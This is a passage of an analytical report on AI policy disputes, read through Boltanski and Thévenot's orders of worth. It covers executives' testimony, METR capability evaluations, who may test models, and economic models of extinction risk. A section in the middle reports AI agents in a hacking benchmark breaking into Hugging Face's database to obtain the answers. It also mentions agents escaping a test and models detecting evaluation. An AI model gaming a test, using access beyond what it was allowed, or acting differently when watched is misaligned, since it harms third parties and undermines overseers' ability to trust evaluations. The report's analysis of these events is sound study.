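Altman's position changed most in 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing "a notable shift in posture" for some industry leaders, including Altman. At the hearing, Altman, Microsoft's president, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave all urged a hands-off approach. Asked whether the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

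Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* reproduces a press account of one of Altman's best-known remarks from that day, in which he calls proposals requiring developers to vet their systems before release "disastrous". Only that one word is a direct quotation. OpenAI already vetted its own models, so he was probably objecting to a requirement for government approval. Mowshowitz asked sarcastically whether OpenAI planned to stop testing, but the remark is poor evidence of that. It is better evidence that Altman had turned against the licensing agency he had proposed two years earlier.

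The three appearances seem to fit the theory. A subcommittee considering rules heard about licences and audits, a committee that wanted to win the AI race heard about speed, and a council of governments heard about democracy. At the United Nations, Altman even repeated the language of the 2025 hearing in order to reject it, saying that competition with other companies was "not a reason to make rash decisions".

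OpenAI's changing interests explain the record equally well. In 2023 it had the leading model, and a licensing system might have burdened its challengers more than it burdened OpenAI. By 2025 the government disliked regulation, and the company had little reason to volunteer for any. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it faced a lawsuit, a senator's demand for documents and a possible liability law. Common international standards would bind its competitors too. Scott Bessent suspected companies of wanting the government to share the blame for a disaster, and a company with that motive would have said much the same to the Council.

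The circumstances had also changed. In 2023, loss of control was mostly a forecast. By September 2026, OpenAI had seen its own agents break out of a test, and that might lead an honest person to ask for rules again, regardless of the audience. We can't separate these explanations using three speeches over forty months, because the audience, the company's interests and the facts all changed between them.

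Further evidence counts against the audience as the main cause. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks on AI legislation in the Senate Commerce Committee. Altman had argued for a light touch before the same committee sixteen months earlier, so interest or events must explain at least part of the change in the company's stance. Backing private talks is not the same as testifying, though, and a company may support a bill mainly because it expects to shape it.

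OpenAI's wording slightly supports the opposite view. Within a week of Altman's speech on democratic decisions, a spokesperson told Roll Call that OpenAI wanted legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". The company's interests are very unlikely to have changed in that time. Altman had spoken to the Council about citizens and accountable governments, while the statement for the Senate was about performance. Both supported rules, so the forum may have changed the justification but not the demand, and Boltanski and Thévenot's claim requires no more than that. But the evidence is limited to two short texts, and as far as anyone knows, Altman did not write the spokesperson's statement.

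Amodei's position has changed less. In July 2023 he testified with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The forum post *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* covers the hearing, and its transcriber was surprised by how much of it dealt with existential risk. Amodei warned then that AI might soon help people make biological weapons, and asked for a system of testing and auditing. Three years later, at the Security Council, he asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

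His consistency might mean that some people keep the same standard from one setting to the next, or only that both audiences wanted to hear about danger. The most useful comparison would be with a hearing like the one in May 2025, where the committee had already decided that the aim was to win.

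## Model evaluations as tests that could settle a dispute

Nobody on the Senate committee could check Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of automated AI research. An evaluation is a structured trial of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and people can check its result. In Boltanski and Thévenot's theory, an evaluation is a test in the industrial order, but a campaigner who wants a law and an investor who wants a reliable product can both accept its result and act on it without first agreeing whether rights or returns matter more. This is why almost everybody in these disputes asks for more evaluations.

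The best-known result is METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* opposes the graph but concedes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople post it on X all the time. The writer Ramez Naam thinks that forecasts drawn from it are badly wrong, but he also measures progress by task length, so he and the forecasters at least know what would count as being right.

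They may still disagree about whether the unit matters. For example, the teacher could have accepted every mark in the examination and still wanted solidarity with the students outside.

### From a feared harm to a decision

An evaluation that leads to action has six parts: a feared harm, a capability that stands in for it, tasks, a score, a threshold and a decision. People can object to each part. This report's matching of their objections to orders of worth is an interpretation, not a published finding.

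The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" fear that AI will automate AI research and outrun people's ability to control it. Somebody has to choose to test for this harm rather than others before anyone measures anything. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender could object on civic grounds that people whom existing systems have already wronged deserve the effort more.

Evaluators can't stage a loss of control to see whether it happens, so they measure a capability that the harm would require, such as completing long software projects unaided. Stark (2020) observes that tests are often proxies for something else. An engineer can object on industrial grounds that writing code is only part of research, and that much of the rest is deciding what to try. A scientist who thinks of discovery as a gift could object on grounds of inspired worth that no set of tasks captures it.

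*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes METR's first set of 170 tasks, drawn from three collections. Skilled people also attempted the tasks, so that METR could express difficulty as the time a human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they come to each task without knowing its background. Somebody who had worked on the same software for ten years and knew whom to ask would be faster. That objection is close to domestic worth, because it concerns a person's place among colleagues. In *Testing AI*, Marres and Sormani (2023) raise the related question of whether trials of AI in supposedly real-world settings still have a "social deficit", meaning they miss the situations in which people use the systems.

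The score is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In a simple version, the probability of success $p$ depends on the time $t$ that a human needs:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a horizon of 20 hours succeeds on 50% of 20-hour tasks and 80% of 5-hour tasks. An employer who cannot accept one failure in five attempts has to consider tasks shorter than 5 hours.

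Statisticians have objected to this score on its own industrial terms. The formula assumes that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model's score therefore rises from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

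METR (2026) acknowledged in January that different conventions for timing the humans could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. For instance, METR had counted only successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the failures and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. The trend is therefore much firmer than any single horizon. It can support an argument that AI is improving fast, but judging whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on that model's own horizon.

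The threshold is the number at which somebody has promised to act. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had promised to stop at 40 hours, one working week, this result would not have shown whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has had inconclusive results when testing against its own thresholds.

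Even a precise measurement would not show where to set the threshold. That depends on how much risk people should have to bear, which is a civic question, and on how much a delay would cost, which a company's investors will want to raise.

The last step is deciding how to respond to the result. Rivals can gain ground if a company pauses, so its managers have a commercial reason to interpret an ambiguous result in the company's favor. The public can object that a company that chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides what follows is judging its own case.

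### How well the tests work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's newest measurements. It estimates that horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, whereas the best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried the same tasks.

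METR needed the new tasks because models were solving more and more of the old ones. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken human contractors eight hours or less. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that to place a model on a scale, a test needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Once a model solves nearly every task, its horizon lies somewhere beyond the longest ones, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can shift the estimate by many hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

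Cotra's forecasts show how confusing the noise can be. In January she guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she thought this was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed in between, but any conclusion drawn from one model's score in March is also loose.

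A benchmark can also become too easy to measure further progress. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research institute. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after releasing it.

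The result settled the dispute over whether AI can solve such problems. The test can no longer show which of the best models is better or how far their abilities exceed it. It was never direct evidence of danger, since solving a hard mathematics problem does not itself cause harm.

Tests work best in the areas where models improve fastest, because both testing and training are easier when a computer can check the answers. Evaluators can easily score thousands of attempts, and developers can train a model by rewarding it for right answers. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures after the first reasoning models of 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

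METR tried some of those tasks in November. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tasks, was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended ones. The evaluators had to rely on their own judgment of what is useful, so critics can question their results more easily than they could question whether a program runs or crashes. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on these hard-to-score tasks.

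The widest gap is between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from Epoch's index of benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models at the start of September, Naam's method gives 26.7 hours, while his ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

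Part of this gap may come from Naam's conversion, since he inferred METR-style horizons from another index. Some of the jobs that staff give a model may also be impossible for anyone. But even if the conversion inflated the ratios fivefold, benchmarks would still overstate what models do at work by a factor of six or more. Naam's complaint that the test measures the wrong thing is industrial, and he supports it with figures that companies chose to release. Few of them came from Anthropic, and he asked all the companies to publish what the public needs to judge for itself, which is a civic demand.

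### The evaluation that became the dispute

A capability can be both frightening and useful. ExploitGym, a benchmark described in a May 2026 paper, measures whether AI agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. A high score would interest criminals, but also people who want to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Whether the ability is dangerous depends on who has the model, what it can access, and what it does when nobody has told it to attack.

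In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that the score would reflect what they could do. Agents looking for the benchmark's solutions got into Hugging Face's production database without permission, as Notes by Lex's *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026) explains.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took over roughly four and a half days. According to Willison's chronology, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible. During those five days, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken in, but the public did not know that the agents came from a safety test.

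The score OpenAI had set out to measure was now useless, because the agents had tried to get the answers. More alarmingly, OpenAI learned that its models could enter another company's systems and had done so for a purpose nobody had given them.

People then disagreed about what had failed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends distinguishing what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. An engineer who looks at the surrounding system sees weak containment, an industrial fault with an industrial repair. Josh Hawley looked at the damage and asked who should pay. Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, that poor security was the real issue in the summer's hacking incident. They said that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the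 company to its product.

Their objection is right about responsibility, since OpenAI built the environment, chose the models and lowered their refusals. But weak containment explains only how the agents could get out, not why they went into another company's database when their task was to solve the problems. Stronger containment would not remove that tendency. If Kokotajlo was right about the agents' alignment scores, the incident discredits more than one benchmark, because another kind of test had given no warning.

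Willison thought the episode made the strongest case so far that unequal access to models was hurting people's ability to secure their software. He was objecting to how the capability was distributed, and measuring its size cannot settle that objection.

Boltanski and Thévenot would describe these people as critics, some of whom want to repair a test and some to replace it. Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, credit Boltanski and Thévenot with taking tests out of the laboratory, but object that the two treat a test like a trial that ends in a judgment. They argue that sociologists should instead study what tests generate, which is most often further tests of other kinds.

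Their main example is the testing of nuclear weapons, whose subjects had not volunteered and could not opt out. After the first explosion in New Mexico in July 1945, Kodak film made in New York State began to fog. A company physicist traced the fault to packaging made from corn husks, which had picked up fallout in Indiana, 1,300 miles from the explosion. In 1958 citizens and scientists in St Louis began asking families to send in children's baby teeth. They collected almost 15,000 in the first year, and found that children born in 1954 had four times as much radioactive strontium in their teeth as those born in 1951. The survey helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

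Much of this fits the events of July. OpenAI's evaluation led to investigations by Hugging Face and METR, a Senate hearing and a dispute over whether three employees had kept their employer's trust. Hugging Face, like the families in St Louis, became part of a test that it had not agreed to join. Marres and Stark also mention that people sometimes call a misstep a test afterwards, as a disclaimer. OpenAI really was running a test, but the word may still have softened the charge, as when ITPro described the break-in as part of a security test "gone wrong".

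The comparison does not justify the same remedy. Banning atmospheric explosions removed the fallout, and governments lost little that the public valued, but if dangerous evaluations were banned, companies would build the same models without finding out what they can do. Most evaluations also stay inside their test environments, whereas every atmospheric explosion released fallout.

Marres and Stark are also better at explaining why a test unsettles people than at helping anyone decide. An official who must allow or forbid a model's release next month cannot wait to see everything the test might bring about. The official has to treat some result as final, and Boltanski and Thévenot's concept of a trial describes that situation better.

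### Who may test

A test can end a dispute only if both sides trust the tester. Developers currently test their own models, outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test some of them, and governments test some themselves or require others to do so. Each tester has weaknesses that critics can point to, and the table lists the objections that seem strongest.

| Tester | What supports its measurements | Industrial objection | Civic objection |
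|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full access to the model and to the people who built it | It gains from a reassuring result | It judges its own case |
| Outside evaluator | Experience with several companies' models | It may see only what the company shows it | The public did not appoint it |
| Government | Legal powers, where a law grants them | It may lack skilled staff | It may put another aim, such as beating China, first |

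Independence therefore has two meanings. In the industrial order, a test is independent if another competent team would get the same result. In the civic order, testers are independent if they answer to the public and the company being tested has no power over what they report. Payment matters under both, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient and to please the client.

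A private tester can be wrong even when a government body with a public mandate relies on its results. Marres and Stark describe how the British Home Office revoked the visas of tens of thousands of students for allegedly cheating in an English test, based on spurious analysis by the private company that ran it. Their other example, Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, is the standard argument against involving manufacturers in testing their own products.

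METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is the best recent case for judging both kinds of independence. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that they had internal benchmark and training data and could interview employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark index since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

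METR thought that AI might account for about 80% of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. Some employees guessed in informal polls that AI had made progress as much as 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight because the employees had not thought about them for long. The most dramatic figures would have made its report more famous, and setting them aside is what independence requires of an evaluator under the industrial standard.

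The terms of access were weaker. Anthropic could decline METR's requests and redact anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason fits two standards. The deletions protect Anthropic's lead in the market, and somebody who wants AI to develop more slowly might also prefer that rivals not learn the company's methods.

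In return, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are but cannot repeat the analysis, which limits the study as an industrial test. It is weaker still as a civic test, because the company under examination decided what the public could see. Naam called the redactions irresponsible from a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

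Outsiders have much more freedom with published results. Fithian and ErnestScribbler both checked METR's time horizons without asking a company for access. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, though, and asked METR for the data. The public cannot send in evidence about unreleased models, as families in St Louis could when they posted baby teeth. Marres and Stark warn that access can shrink after a scandal. When journalists and researchers exposed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, Facebook tightened its rules, and several tools for independent research stopped working.

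### Tests that leave public view

The shift from published benchmarks to confidential inspections resembles a change in how institutions choose people for jobs, loans and university places. *The displacement of reality tests* (Cardon and John-Mathews, 2023) describes this change and distinguishes four test formats. In a performance test, such as an examination, only what the candidate does on the day counts. A form test applies fixed criteria, such as income or number of children. A file test adds documents and a jury's impression of them, often with an interview. In a continuous test, a machine-learning system scores people from traces of their daily lives, and there may be no set time when the test takes place.

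In this account, critics push institutions from one format to the next. They complain that examinations ignore people's circumstances and that forms reduce people to categories, and institutions respond by collecting more information. Cardon and John-Mathews compare two sets of data on people seeking loans. The older set has 20 variables, such as employment and credit history, for each of 1,000 people. The newer set includes purchases, phone calls, movements and social media posts. It describes each person in far more detail, but applicants can no longer see a rule, compare themselves with others or show that the result was unfair. The company that holds the data, and its experts, can also keep changing the test, which makes it hard to criticise.

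AI evaluations have moved in a similar direction, partly for the same reason. FrontierMath is an exam with problems and a mark. METR's study of Anthropic was closer to the review of a file, in which evaluators formed a judgment after weighing scores, interviews and internal records. In his recommendations to the Senate, Marius Hobbhahn proposed embedded evaluations, which would follow a model throughout its development and so come close to a continuous test. Each change answers a fair complaint that the earlier kind of test was too narrow, but it also relies more on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

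The part of the argument about power applies less well to AI evaluations. In Cardon and John-Mathews's cases, the lender sees the applicant's data, but the applicant does not see the rule. In an AI evaluation, the company being tested usually has more information than its examiner and can black out parts of the file, so secrecy protects the company.

Evaluators also have no equivalent of the lender's records of which loans people repaid. A machine-learning system can learn what a risky borrower looks like from thousands of those loans, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to learn what a dangerous model looks like. Evaluators therefore still need to choose a capability that stands in for the harm and defend that choice in words.

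Cardon and John-Mathews regret that tests stop being public rituals when they become part of everyday life. But Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and a test that a model cannot tell apart from ordinary use would give better evidence of how it behaves. Evaluators can hide a test from the model without hiding it from the public. In the French school-leaving examination, one of Cardon and John-Mathews's examples, candidates do not see the questions until the day, but the public knows who sets the exam, how examiners mark it and what the pass mark is.

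## Attempts to weigh lives, growth and risk on one scale

An evaluation can show that a new model completes longer tasks than the last one, but an official who accepts the result still has to decide whether the next model is worth the danger. On Boltanski and Thévenot's account, no formula can settle this, because the orders of worth have no common measure. Yet economists compare growth with the risk of human extinction using formulas that give definite answers. If the comparison is sound, lives and growth seem to have a common measure.

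### Commensuration and the value of a life

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Espeland and Stevens define commensuration as comparing different entities by a common metric. They analyse it as a form of power and see political stakes in calling something incommensurable too. Commensuration fixes how much safety a unit of growth is worth, whereas a compromise leaves this open.

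A common scale can prevail even when the people subject to it reject it. Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to a magazine's rankings. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland recalls that the magazine used one algorithm for every school, including those with a public service mission. Deans resented seeing everything their schools did reduced to a single number. They tried to resist the rankings but failed because applicants used them to choose schools.

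Governments already weigh lives against money. US agencies routinely value an average American life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules, and some AI laws state their thresholds in deaths and dollars. Economists infer the $10 million figure from what people pay to avoid small risks, not from what anyone would accept in exchange for being killed. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death.

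### Jones's model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, applies this method to AI. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a small risk that it kills everyone. Jones spreads the $10 million over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 a year. Average consumption was about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

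People gain from using the AI until the value of a year of life, $v$, has risen to the ratio of growth to risk:

$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly probability of extinction and $c^*$ is the level of consumption at which to stop. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, so a year of life becomes worth more consumption, and at some point further growth no longer justifies the risk.

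With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, and $v$ has to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on utility, economists' measure of how much a person benefits from consumption. If utility is logarithmic, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and $v$ rises slowly. Jones found that it would then be optimal to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

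Economists describe how fast the benefit of extra consumption fades by a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it is best to stop using AI after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total chance of extinction has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5. This is below 6, the assumed value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, so it is best never to start.

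Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is. Richards and colleagues' comparison with Pascal's wager does not apply to his method, because he sets the utility of death at zero, which makes extinction a finite loss.

### A worked example

A simpler, illustrative version needs only a one-time risk. Suppose AI either kills everyone at once or raises consumption for good. Let $u_0$ be the utility of a year of life now and $u_1$ its utility afterwards. The gamble raises expected utility if $(1-\delta)u_1 > u_0$, so the highest acceptable risk is

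$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{u_0}{u_1}$$

If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is valued at 6, logarithmic utility is $6 + \ln c$, where $c$ is consumption. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, utility is $7 - 1/c$, which also equals 6 today but can never exceed 7.

| Consumption after AI | Limit with logarithmic utility | Limit with a coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1 − 6/6.69 = 10% | 1 − 6/6.5 = 8% |
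| Rises tenfold | 1 − 6/8.30 = 28% | 1 − 6/6.9 = 13% |
| Rises without limit | Approaches 100% | 1 − 6/7 = 14% |

Someone who thinks a year of life is worth only three years of consumption would replace the 6 with 3 and the 7 with 4. The ceiling in the last cell would then be 25%.

With a coefficient of 2, Jones calculates that the highest acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited wealth is 7.1%. This is half the figure in the table because he assumes that people who refuse AI still get 2% richer every year. If AI produces growth of 10% a year and also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, since longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units and richer people value life more.

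Jones lists things he left out, including spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk has fallen. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version showed that pausing could be optimal in cases he had missed. Others can check a formula and its code for such errors, which they can't do with a slogan about progress or doom.

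Two later papers take the risk as given and consider how much to spend on reducing it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, studied scenarios in which AI takes over and concluded that the world was investing alarmingly little in AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, started from a 1% risk over the next decade. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. Allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, he put the best level of spending at 15.8% of GDP a year in his baseline case. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, the best level averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the draws, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending could hardly reduce it.

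A more basic objection is that these models assume a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans, as *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out. Critics of AI warnings dispute this assumption.

### Whose lives go into the sum

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive and compares years of life instead of consumption. He assumes they would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it succeeded and medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400. By the same division as in the worked example, launching at once raises life expectancy if the risk is below $1 - 40/1400$, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be $1 - 40/60$, or 33%.

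Bostrom's fuller models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allow for waiting while safety improves, and for many inputs they favour a delay of a few years at most. When he introduced the paper on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. One commenter expected people to fixate on them anyway, and to argue for acceleration by citing a calculation that, in the commenter's view, leaves out almost every moral problem. Someone replied, defending the paper as one part of a more complex view.

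Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. Jones found that this lowers the acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, because all those future people would live longer too.

AI systems themselves might count in such a weighing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a number between 0 and 1 to represent how much AI agents' consumption counts as a benefit to society. At 0, resources that the agents use for themselves are pure waste. At 1, the agents are treated as humanity's successors, and even a collapse of human consumption is acceptable if the agents do well enough. Economists could not determine which value to use by measurement.

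Averages also hide how gains and losses are distributed. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, poorer people have more to gain from growth and would accept a larger risk than rich people, so any single limit on risk goes against some people's preferences. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers a household that cannot buy the assets that would profit most from AI, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies. Total consumption rises, but the household may lose its share and cannot insure against the loss. It can then be rational for the household to veto the technology, even though the economy as a whole would gain. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good.

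The scale was supposed to settle these disputes, but people now continue them by arguing about its inputs. Critics can attack the curve, the value of a life or the list of people who count, and changing any of these can reverse the answer. A formula that one side rejects can't serve as a higher standard for both, so the orders remain incommensurable.

### Consent, and the price of not calculating

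In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump his car over an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone inside. In his comparison, the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives an advanced model might endanger.

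This objection can be read as civic, though that is an interpretation and not a published finding. It concerns who may decide, so a better estimate of the benefits would not answer it. But Häggström admits that medicine's rule of informed consent is hard to apply to AI. If everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and without a veto, some people would bear a risk they had refused. He therefore asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

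Bostrom's paper, which sharpened the disagreement, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and notes that 170,000 people die every day. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree to the risk first. No institution could hold such a vote, and an economist may ask whether people have consented to the losses caused by waiting for one.

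More generally, the economist replies that a society that refuses to calculate still puts a price on lives. Jones recalls that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP in limiting the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If output is $85,000 a person, the loss was about $3,400 each. Americans would then have paid about $1.1 million per life saved if the loss had removed the whole risk, or about $2.3 million if it had removed half. Few people thought of lockdowns as a purchase, but anyone can work out the amount paid per life afterwards and ask why it is so far below the $10 million that agencies use elsewhere.

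The reply is right that every policy trades some lives against something else, and that stating the rate makes inconsistencies easier to find. But the reply doesn't establish who should choose the rate. The taxi passenger can admit that her refusal puts a value on five minutes and still say that the driver had no right to decide for her.

### Probabilities of catastrophe as a common currency

Each of these calculations needs a probability of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. People in the debate state their own estimates instead, often under the name "p(doom)". These estimates give them a rough common measure, so an engineer and a senator who share no theory of the danger can at least compare 2% with 20%.

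The most cited figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Unlike opinion polls of voters, the survey is an industrial kind of evidence, because the respondents were asked for their competence. In answer to one version of a question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

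In the worked example, the choice between these two averages determines whether the risk is worth taking. With a coefficient of 2, doubling consumption is enough to justify a 5% risk, but no amount of wealth justifies a 16.2% risk. If every respondent is equally credible, the mean of 16.2% is the right input, because expected utility depends on the average probability. However, a few very high answers pull the mean up, and nobody knows whether those respondents are the best informed.

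Changing the question's wording had a limited effect on the median answer. The *FAQ* by AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, reports that three of the four variants gave a median of 5% and the fourth gave 10%. All four mention extinction or something like it, so they can't show how researchers would have answered an open question about AI's worst effects. One variant covered only the next 100 years. Its answers were similar to those for the other variants, which may mean that researchers expect any catastrophe within a century, or that many chose a small round number without thinking much about dates.

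Who answers matters much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a nearly identical question to the audience at a Harvard event, and the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' figure. The study lists several likely reasons, including that the audience chose to attend, that they ticked ranges instead of writing a number, and that AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. The question also had an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" development. A single comparison cannot separate these causes.

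Estimates by named individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The figures are not all comparable, because some are for extinction and others for a permanent loss of power. According to the paper, no objective probability is available, but subjective ones are important inputs for policy.

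Papers citing the survey have used very different figures. Jones cited it in 2025 and chose a baseline of 1% to be conservative. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of when states would gain from a moratorium, used 15% and called it evidence-based, while noting the uncertainty in the underlying studies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its claim of a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant by citing the finding that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which means 62% put the chance below 10%.

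People who call talk of extinction a distraction reject p(doom) as a common measure because it leaves out present risks. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* lists such risks, which involve discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

An estimated probability of extinction can guide a decision only if people also say how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving all 35 of a series of 35 releases would be $0.98^{35}$, or about 49%.

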